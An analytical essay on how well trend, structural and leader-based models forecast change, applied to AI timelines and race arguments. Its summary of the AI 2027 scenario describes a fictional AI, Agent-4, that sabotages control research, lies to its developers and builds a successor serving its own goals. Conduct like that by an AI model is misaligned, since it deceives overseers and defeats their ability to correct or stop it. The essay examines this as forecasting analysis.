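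Farmer and Lafond's results also have a selection problem, because they dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. Someone forecasting a new technology doesn't yet know whether it will improve. Knowing more about causes may not improve forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on the passage of time with forecasts based on cumulative production, on the theory that firms learn by making things. The production-based forecasts were only slightly more accurate.

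Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and governments after its invention, seems less regular than cost. Farmer and Lafond warned of this, and their own rough extrapolation supports the warning. They projected that solar power would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The International Energy Agency's optimistic scenario, in which solar panels generate 16% of electricity in 2050, will very probably prove too low.

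### The Political Instability Task Force

The leading structural forecasts come from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. Goldstone led this work as well. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. They counted civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, genocides, collapses of state authority and sudden shifts away from democracy, including bloodless coups. Unlike the list of structural-demographic crises, their study included stable countries for comparison. They matched each of the 117 usable cases with three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around that time, and looked at conditions two years before the instability began.

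Four variables were enough. The table shows how much each one multiplied the odds of instability, with the others held constant.

| Condition two years earlier | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factional politics | Full autocracy | 37 |
| Four or more neighbours in armed conflict | Fewer than four | 22 |
| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile | The 25th percentile | 7 |
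| State-led discrimination against a minority | None | 2 |

The first two figures are rough, with a plausible range of about 14 to 101 for factional democracies, where sharply polarised blocs compete and refuse to compromise. The model is structural in the strict sense because it does not include who the leader is or what year it is. It also gives less weight to population and the economy, and more to political institutions, than Goldstone's earlier theory did.

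The model correctly classified just over 80% of the countries that became unstable and just over 80% of those that didn't. People often quote this figure without the base rate. Onsets of instability made up a quarter of the cases in the sample, but worldwide they occurred in only 1.9% of country-years, or about 19 in every 1,000. In 1,000 country-years, a model with 80% accuracy on both groups would flag about 15 of the 19 onsets, along with nearly 200 country-years in which nothing happened, so roughly one in fourteen of its warnings would be right. Someone who always predicted "no onset" would be right 98% of the time but would never identify a country about to become unstable.

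For this reason, the model ranks countries by risk well but is poor at predicting the year of an onset. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half the countries that enter the top tenth of risk have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. Governments have found such rankings useful. According to slides by Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy, the models came into active use around 2005, and superforecasters are about as accurate.

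Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, reassessed the model over a longer period. They found that its predictive power varied a good deal, was relatively poor in recent years, and had peaked between 1995 and 2004. Goldstone and colleagues had used that decade for their hardest test, in which they estimated the model only on earlier data and then forecast each year in turn. This was a fair test on unseen data, but it fell in an unusually favourable period.

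Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 explain only part of the decline. The uprisings broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as fairly safe. They also found that two other conflict models had similar trouble, and they conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If so, a structural premise can be right for several decades and then fail, even though it includes no date.

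The Task Force model puts all rich democracies in a low-risk group, while Turchin expected growing instability in the United States in the 2010s. The decade brought many more protests but no civil war or fall of the government, so both forecasts can count as correct, depending on how the outcome is defined.

### War deaths and uprisings

In a newer and harder contest, ViEWS, a conflict early-warning project, asked research teams to forecast deaths from armed conflict for every month from July 2024 to June 2025. According to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), teams had to give a range of possible values with their probabilities, which was new to the field. Without the probabilities, a forecast of 50 deaths could mean either that 50 is very likely or that there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 1,000.

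*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one entry, reports that teams submitted their forecasts by the end of June 2024 and that the organisers locked them until the outcomes were known, so nobody could adjust a model to fit events. Both papers came out before the year was over, so neither reports results. Simple benchmarks should be hard to beat. Most countries have no such deaths in most months, so a forecast of no change is nearly always right, and a more sophisticated model can do better only in the few places where a war starts, ends or suddenly grows.

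Nonviolent uprisings appear to be harder still to forecast. In *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015) compared several theories, including ones that stress grievances, the resources a movement can mobilise, and openings in the political system. Political openings predicted best, but when they combined the strongest variables from all the theories to forecast uprisings in 2011 and 2012, they got mixed results. Chenoweth and Ulfelder suggest giving more weight to people's choices and less to structural conditions.

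A thought experiment by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why knowing the structure may help forecasters so little here. A hundred people stand in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will join if one other person is rioting, one will join if two are, and so on up to 99. All of them end up rioting. If someone who needs two others replaces the person who needed one, only the first person riots, though a survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds.

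Iran in 1978 and 1979 may have been such a case. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020), a study of oil wealth and nonviolent resistance, cites Charles Kurzman's finding that Iranians rose up even when objective conditions did not favour success. Armed rebellions probably depend more than nonviolent uprisings on things analysts can measure, such as money, weapons and terrain.

Poor forecasts from structural models are weak evidence that individual choices determined the outcome, because the models may have lacked the right structural variable or used bad data.

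### The forecast of Soviet decline

The best-known successful structural forecast predates all of these: the sociologist Randall Collins predicted the decline of Soviet power in lectures in 1980 and in a book in 1986. He argued from a general theory of territorial power, which holds that states tend to expand if they have more people and wealth than their rivals, or if they are on the edge of a region and so have enemies on fewer sides. States on the edge eventually lose that advantage as they expand. By the 1980s the Soviet Union faced the United States, western Europe, Japan and China, which together had far more people and wealth, and it was paying to hold distant territory. Collins expected it to lose eastern Europe and break up along the lines of its ethnic republics.

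That is much more specific than "growing instability", and few Western specialists agreed with him at the time. But he expected the process to take decades, and his theory gave no reason to expect collapse in 1991 rather than 2011. Others forecast the Soviet collapse for different reasons. The dissident Andrei Amalrik expected it to happen in the early 1980s, after a war with China, and the French demographer Emmanuel Todd inferred it in 1976 partly from rising infant mortality. When several people predict the same event for different reasons, one of them may be right about the outcome for the wrong reasons.

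### Leaders who died in office

Hardly anyone has a scored record of forecasting what individual leaders will do, so the best evidence on the great-actor model comes from studies of cause and effect. A leader's effect is hard to isolate because leaders do not come and go at random. A recession can bring down a government, and growth may then recover under a successor who did nothing to help.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths does not depend on the economy. They had data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries after 1945 and could use 57 of the deaths. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times in the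 same countries.

The variance of the shift was 31% higher. If one leader's quality is unrelated to the next one's, this implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. As a check, Jones and Olken moved the dates of death five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared. Earlier growth also did not predict when leaders died.

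The effect came from autocracies, where the figure was 2.1 points, and was strongest where no political parties or legislature restrained the ruler. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, but with so few deaths they could easily have missed a modest one. Wars were no more or less common after a leader's death, but again the numbers were small.

A second study, Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009), compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Whether an attempt succeeds often depends on luck. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off. A country whose autocrat was killed was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived. Jones and Olken conclude that "small sources of randomness can have a pronounced effect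 on history."

These findings support William James against Plekhanov, at least for rulers whom nobody can restrain. They also imply that an autocrat's death makes economic growth harder to forecast. After the 57 natural and accidental deaths, growth rose in some countries and fell in others, and the average change was almost zero. Neither the leader's age nor time in office predicted the direction of the change. A forecaster who knows only that an autocrat has died should therefore keep the same central forecast and widen the range around it, by about a quarter on Jones and Olken's figures. This makes the forecast less accurate, although most of the uncertainty existed before the death.

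To do better, the forecaster would have to know who will lead next and what that person will do. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. When Mao died in September 1976, a forecaster had to choose among his widow's radical faction, the little-known Hua Guofeng, and Deng Xiaoping, who was out of office in disgrace. Hua took over and had the radicals arrested within a month, but Deng had displaced him by the end of 1978. Fast growth is part of the case people make for rulers like Deng and Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, as *Leader Value Added Assessing the Growth Contribution of Individual National Leaders* points out, but they make that case after seeing the growth.

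The assassination study finds that successful attempts shift outcomes in one direction on average, so a great-actor forecast can predict the likely direction of change if an attempt succeeds. Forecasters still have to predict whether it will succeed.

### Direction, risk and timing

The three models have different strengths, and none of them is good at dates.

| Model | Direction | Level of risk | Timing |
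|---|---|---|---|
| Trend-collision | Good for technology costs, one loose success for political instability | Good for costs, where errors are well understood | Poor, even when both trends are simple and well measured |
| Structural | Randall Collins's forecast is a striking single case | Its main strength, though accuracy drifts over the decades | Poor, since most countries at high risk stay calm in any one year |
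| Great-actor | Little to go on before the leader is known | Shows where outcomes vary most, which is under unchecked rulers | Poor, because deaths and successions are hard to foresee |

Arguments about AI often need more than the forecasting record supports. Thousands of scored forecasts support the claim that computing costs will keep falling. There is also decent support for the claim that some kinds of government are more likely than others to fail under pressure, though the pattern may shift. But the claim that AI will reach some level before legislatures respond depends on both the pace of technology and the pace of politics, and only the first has a measured rate and a known spread of errors. Nobody has done the equivalent of Farmer and Lafond's work for legislatures, so anyone who names the year is relying on their own judgement about politics.

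## AI 2027: capability rises faster than oversight

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), is the best-known forecast that gives a year for the arrival of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, produced it with help from the blogger Scott Alexander. The scenario describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has two alternative endings, and in one of them AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

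*AI 2027* tells a story that its authors did not think was likely to happen exactly as written. When they published it, 2027 was their most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning about a 20% chance that events move at least that fast. Lifland said in the podcast interview AXRP's *50* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Adding detail makes the whole story less likely, since a story with seven independent steps, each 80% likely, has only a 21% chance of coming true.

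The broader claim of *AI 2027* does not depend on every step in its scenario. In *AI 2040*, a sequel from July 2026, the AI Futures Project writes that it had predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Many routes could lead to either outcome, so the most important premises are those that most routes share.

### From automated research to a committee vote

The causal chain begins when OpenBrain decides to concentrate on AI that speeds up AI research, to stay ahead of its American rivals and China. AI 2027 tracks the effect with a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks the company would have needed, without AI, to make the algorithmic improvements it now makes in one week. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March (when AI takes over all the coding), 10 in June and 50 in September. By then OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its newest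 model, Agent-4, at about 50 times human thinking speed. Progress speeds up much less than that workforce would suggest, because experiments still need scarce computer chips.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its strongest models in-house, so few people outside the company know what they can do, apart from a few dozen officials and some Chinese spies. In mid-2026 China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, gives in to the hawks in his party and starts to nationalise AI research. In February 2027 the US President follows his advisers from the technology industry and decides not to nationalise OpenBrain. Chinese agents then steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

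From then on, officials in Washington believe that slowing down means losing to China. In July, OpenBrain's American rivals lobby for rules to restrain it, but it already has the President's support. In August, Chinese overtures about arms control produce no agreement. AI is deeply unpopular, and the White House responds with job training and unemployment insurance while continuing the race.

In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research that could bring it under control. Managers are reluctant to stop using it because the evidence is circumstantial and China is two months behind. A whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company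 managers and officials, which has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, officials come to rely on it, and the President rejects a Chinese offer of a pause. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Researchers prove that Agent-4 has been lying, shut it down and build models whose reasoning they can read. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to transfer rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The race with China continues until the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty in July 2028. Humanity survives, but ten to twenty executives and officials control the most powerful technology in the world.

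### Sorting the premises

The scenario uses all three models of social change. The table lists its main premises about people, firms and states.

| Premise | What would have to change for it to fail | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Firms use their best AI for AI research and keep much of it secret | Competition or disclosure rules | Structural |
| China steals a model before OpenBrain's security is good enough | The date of better security | Trend-collision |
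| The White House races on although AI is unpopular | The rivalry with China | Structural |
| The public learns of the danger only two months before superintelligence | The date of the leak, or the pace of research | Trend-collision |
| The committee votes to continue, or to slow down | Two of its members | Great-actor |

The premise about firms is fairly clearly structural, because a different chief executive at OpenBrain would face the same rivals and the same reward for automating research. The premise about the White House is less clearly so. The President listens to technology executives, decides against nationalisation and doesn't pursue China's overtures, and another politician who could realistically have won the office might have chosen differently. AI 2027's causal account holds only if fear of China would lead almost any President to make similar choices, a claim for which theories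 of technology races offer some support.

Both endings start from the same leak, public anger and two-month gap with China. "AI 2027" explains the committee's vote to slow down by public pressure and the members' own fears, but the pressure is just as strong in the other ending, so only the members' judgement can differ. At 6–4, the result reverses if two people change their minds. In Sidney Hook's terms, the members and the whistleblower are "eventful" because they make history without needing special talent.

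The committee members' power also depends on when they meet. In the race ending, December 2027 is probably the last month when people have a plausible chance of staying in control, so a committee that first met in the spring of 2028 could have voted 10–0 to stop without changing the outcome.

### The arithmetic of two dates

The timing part of the argument compares two uncertain dates. Let dangerous capability arrive on average *C* years from now, with a standard deviation of σ*C*, and adequate oversight on average *O* years from now, with a standard deviation of σ*O*. If the errors are normal and independent, the gap between the dates is also normal, and the chance that capability comes first is

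Φ((*O* − *C*)/√(σ*C*² + σ*O*²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. The values below are invented, with σ*C* = 1.5 years and σ*O* = 3 years throughout.

| Case | *C* | *O* | Chance that capability comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 5 | 81% |
| Alarm brings oversight forward | 2 | 3 | 62% |
| Rivalry delays oversight | 2 | 7 | 93% |
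| AI research speeds up and politics does not react | 1 | 5 | 88% |
| AI research speeds up and oversight comes a year earlier too | 1 | 4 | 81% |

Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from politics. If forecasters halved their uncertainty about capability, the starting figure would move only from 81% to 83%. Much of the published work on AI timelines is about estimating *C*, and the social half of the calculation gets far less attention.

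Anyone who treats the two dates as independent assumes that approaching danger does not speed up the response, although the formula does not show this assumption. Adding a correlation does not fix the problem by itself. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same averages, the chance that capability comes first rises to 88%, because the two dates tend to move together and the three-year gap between them varies less. The chance falls only if alarm shortens the gap.

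Another way to model the response is to measure time from when people recognise the danger. Suppose they recognise it *A* years before it arrives and institutions need *L* years to act. The danger then arrives before institutions can act whenever *L* is longer than *A*, regardless of the calendar year. In the scenario, *A* is about two months. With that much warning, a government that needs two years to pass and enforce a law would be too late in 2037 as well as in 2027. In this model, the premise that OpenBrain can keep its progress secret matters more than the date in the title.

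*AI 2027* includes a public reaction against AI. Ten thousand people protest in Washington in late 2026, and OpenBrain's net approval is −35% by July 2027. But the scenario assumes that this reaction stays weak until the leak, because few people know enough to be frightened, and that fear of China holds it back afterwards. The scenario could not easily include the effect of its own warning. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read it. Reading it did not commit him to any action, but a description of the danger reached a senior official well before the danger arises in the story, where officials at that level are still taking in the idea of superintelligence in mid-2027.

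### Technical predictions so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. By July, more data had raised the figure to about 75%. Some results from the AI Futures Project's grading show how mixed the picture was:

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
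| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First valuation of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the headline figure by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%, but 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative than direct measures of what AI can do.

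Critics looked instead at how much AI was speeding up AI research, which drives the rest of the scenario. The outcome was only about 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. The AI Futures Project replied that this score was arguably too harsh, because it had set the starting level for early 2025 too high, before the evaluation organisation METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By the project's later estimate, AI was helping about as much in late 2025 as it had thought AI was helping at the start of the year. That explains the low score, but it also means that the project misjudged the level of its most important variable at the time it was writing.

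People outside the team also criticized the statistical model behind the dates, and Lifland accepted some of their points. A revision in July 2025 made the median date for fully automated coding a year and a half later. The team later found that they had incorrectly drawn one of their main graphs, which showed how long a coding task AI can complete. Real progress was at 66% of the pace on the published curve, but 104% of the pace their model implied.

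Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which other forecasters made similar errors. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

### Political predictions so far

Almost none of the graded predictions concern governments or voters. The one closest to politics, OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals, was wrong, and this matters for the ending. If rivals are a month behind, one company's vote to slow down mainly changes which company is in front. A decision to slow down would then have to cover the whole industry, which weakens the great-actor premise and makes the structural one more important.

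Some of *AI 2027*'s predictions about China for 2026 have done well. It predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind American ones in mid-2026. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in October, has a combined benchmark score that an American model first exceeded six months earlier. *AI 2027* also predicted that smuggled chips would remain important. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a report that at least two Chinese data centres were running advanced Nvidia chips that the United States had not approved for export to China. Both predictions largely extended conditions that already held in 2025, so a forecast of no change would have scored about as well.

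AI 2027 also made the riskier prediction that Beijing would start merging its AI companies into one state-led project in mid-2026. No public sign of this had appeared by early December, although the merger takes a year in the scenario and its early steps might not be visible. Public alarm in the United States had already risen by then, well before the large backlash that the scenario places in October 2027. The theft, the leak and the committee are all set in 2027, so nobody can check those predictions yet.

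Abu Baker argues that the real gap with China is large enough for American companies to pause briefly, perhaps for a month, without losing the lead. The size of the gap matters to the committee's vote because the case for continuing depends on China being two months behind. In the story, the gap is that small only because China stole OpenBrain's model. Without the theft, OpenBrain might have had time to investigate Agent-4 and still stay ahead, so how well companies guard their models affects politics as well as technology.

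### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Much of the scenario's credibility comes from "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay Kokotajlo published in August 2021 that forecast AI's development year by year. More than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw developments that few others were publicly predicting: training runs costing $100 million, models that reason step by step in text, and the use of more computing power to generate answers.

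Kokotajlo's political predictions were less accurate. He correctly foresaw sweeping American controls on chip exports, but Alexander notes that they came in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected did not happen. Two predictions are too few to measure anyone's skill, and people remember this essay among the many forecasts of 2021 because it turned out well. Still, the pattern matches the broader record, in which technical trends are easier to forecast than political reactions. *AI 2027* warns that its own forecast is much less grounded after 2026, when it stops extending trends and starts to depend on AI speeding up AI development.

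### The November 2026 update

The team moved its forecasts later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the team's forecasts slightly earlier again.

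The change on November 10 was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main reason is a METR investigation of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the investigation, in which METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined set of tests about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the recent acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about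 0.7, Lifland and colleagues use a speed-up of about 1.7 times due to AI. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

The evidence is strong enough to justify a big change, but it comes from one company, and the 80% is explicitly a guess. METR also had evidence that faster growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but removed it from the public version.

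Lifland and colleagues support the new date by extrapolating several trends, including those in AI's research judgement, in how much employees say AI speeds up their work, and in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Every reason they give for the earlier date concerns technology. They discuss social factors in other parts of their argument. Their forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", they recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and they warn that China could probably steal the method for training such a system.

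Assuming no slowdown makes a large difference to the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If a slowdown is 20% likely, the overall chance is 50%. If news of the acceleration frightens governments and companies enough to make a slowdown 50% likely, the overall chance falls to 35%. A reader who takes the published forecast as a plain prediction for 2027 is therefore also assuming that no slowdown will happen, a political question the forecasters left open.

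Not everyone accepts the technical evidence either. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from people who shortened their own forecasts and from many sceptics. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that even the lower figure called for a serious plan. They disagreed about *C* in the two-dates calculation, and neither estimate covers how long governments would take to respond.

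## Two arguments that competition leaves no choice

Ege Erdil, who gave the lower estimate in that debate, is also a founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. He doubts the early date, but he and his co-founders think AI that fully replaces human workers is certain to come. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay the water. The three founders welcome full automation because they expect it to bring great wealth and cures for disease.

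Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is much more anxious. His essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) will arrive by about 2027. He expects the US to race China to superintelligence, and the US government to take charge of the American effort. Although the attitudes behind them are opposite, both arguments depend on the premise that anyone who holds back is replaced by someone who doesn't.

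### Why holding back seems pointless

Mechanize's argument starts with two competing companies. One gives a cleaner a better vacuum, and the other builds a robot that needs no cleaner. The second company can put a thousand robots in a thousand rooms without hiring anyone, so it wins the market. Mechanize says the same applies to countries, because a country that refused AI would grow more slowly and fall far behind.

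In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000 Iraqi soldiers. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and perhaps even a lead of months. He therefore expects arms control to fail, because a country that cheated and got a few months ahead might gain a decisive advantage. The superpowers could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little.

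The premise counts as structural under the sorting test. Mechanize's founders expect the same result whoever runs the companies, and Aschenbrenner expects a government project "regardless of the Administration". Both conclusions depend on there being an advantage to being first, and moving a date by a few years would not change them.

Both arguments also allow for delay. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a long enough lead to pause during the race, perhaps for six months, to make its systems safer. Mechanize's founders object to delay because it would postpone the benefits of automation, but how good those benefits will be is a separate judgement that doesn't follow from competition. If institutions need a few years to prepare, a delay of that length could matter a great deal even if the technology is certain to arrive.

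The delay one competitor can cause by dropping out depends on how many others remain. Suppose, for illustration, that each competitor has a 30% chance of making a breakthrough in any given year. With four competitors, the average wait is 1.3 years. If one drops out, it rises to 1.5 years, a delay of two or three months. With only two competitors, one dropping out causes a delay of about 16 months. The saying "if we don't, someone else will" is therefore much closer to the truth in a crowded field than in one with two or three leaders.

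Luke Drago, who co-founded a rival start-up, makes a different objection in *Technocalvinism*. He asks why Mechanize needs to persuade talented engineers to join if the result is already fixed. This objection is weak, because a firm can profit from being first even when the result is inevitable. But Mechanize's essay does end with a job advertisement, and its authors gain if readers believe its argument.

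### Where Aschenbrenner needs particular people

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He predicts that as AI improves, scientists and officials will come to agree that superintelligence is close, and a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies will alarm Washington. He expects the labs to then merge "voluntarily", Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He compares this to March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring COVID-19 to shutting down within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

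He also says that the project is inevitable, but he calls its competence perhaps "the most important free variable", and that depends on who runs it. In *Parting Thoughts* he estimates that a few hundred people understand what is coming, and writes that the fate of the world rests on them for the next few years. So his claim that the state will take over is structural, but his claim that this could end well depends on great actors. He also uses a trend-collision premise, because he thinks it matters whether the government steps in two years before AI starts to improve itself rapidly or halfway through that process.

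His own historical example raises a doubt about the structural part, because it took two years and several persistent individuals to get the government to respond to a rival's possible bomb. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the government gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for research. It did not begin a full effort until December 1941, after a British report that American officials had ignored for months. Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted the letter, believed that slow officials had delayed the work by at least a year.

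Another objection is that the argument helps to create the race it describes. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls it "performative" because officials who accept that superintelligence is a contest between nations will behave in ways that make it one. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. A congressional commission on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in November 2024, five months after the essays appeared. But *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing the idea for years, so the commission might have made the recommendation without the essays.

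*The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI* (Nusca, 2025) reports that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who also take the Chinese threat seriously, opposed such a project. They argued that China would not let the United States build a decisive weapon unopposed, and might sabotage the effort. If they are right, a state that falls behind could sabotage its rival's project instead of racing or giving up.

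### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the premise mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

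A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has added a risk of ε for nothing, at a cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

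*s* = μ/(*en*),

and if μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
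| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in every row, but there are exceptions elsewhere. For example, if μ is 10, so that skill matters far more than cutting corners, and teams know only their own capability, the risk at *e* = 1 falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to gamble. What teams know also affects when they gamble. Teams that know only their own capability gamble when they are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it gambles if the runner-up is close behind.

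The model supports some of Aschenbrenner's advice, since a longer lead makes the leader safer and merging labs reduces the number of teams. But competition alone does not determine the risk in the model, where the same race can carry anything from no risk to a 67% risk depending on three numbers.

The result depends on several assumptions. In the model, safety work always slows a team down, although in practice some of it also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The first team to finish takes everything. No team can drop out or sign an agreement, and there is no regulator. Every team builds AI by assumption, so the model can't be evidence for Mechanize's claim that somebody will.

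The assumption about enmity probably matters most for the real race, because enmity depends on what leaders believe. An American president who thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as extinction has an *e* of 1. A successor who thinks it would be bad but survivable has a lower *e* and would accept less risk to win. A structural model can therefore include a great-actor premise as the value of one parameter.

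The teams in the model also never overestimate each other. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared Germany would build one, but by 1942 the German army had given up on producing a bomb for the war. American investigators learned this in late 1944, and the United States kept working on its own bomb.

### Dafoe on competition and technology

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offers a more general reason to expect the premise to hold. Historians who reject technological determinism often say that technology only opens a door, to which Dafoe replied in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." He argues that people can choose how to live for a while, but a group that adopts a more powerful technology eventually puts pressure on its neighbours, who adopt it too or lose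 resources and territory. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt technology faster when they fear attack or coercion.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The government brought gunmakers under central control and paid them not to make guns. By Dafoe's account, the country lost the technology for about two centuries. Historians dispute how complete the loss was, since local armouries kept their old matchlocks and farmers used guns against wild animals. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon, and within 15 years a new regime had set out to copy Western industry.

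The case supports the premise but also shows that competition can work slowly. Japan held back for some 200 years because the sea protected it and Europeans had little interest in invading. Those who hold back lose out only as fast as rivals can exploit their restraint, so the argument about AI depends almost entirely on how quickly better models lead to greater wealth or military power. Dafoe also thinks military competition has weakened in modern times.

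The mechanism selects for power, whether or not people end up better off. Dafoe mentions evidence that farming made many people less healthy, but farming societies spread anyway. This is a problem for Mechanize, because if competition would impose full automation on everyone whether or not they wanted it, the fact that it is coming is no reason to think it will be good.

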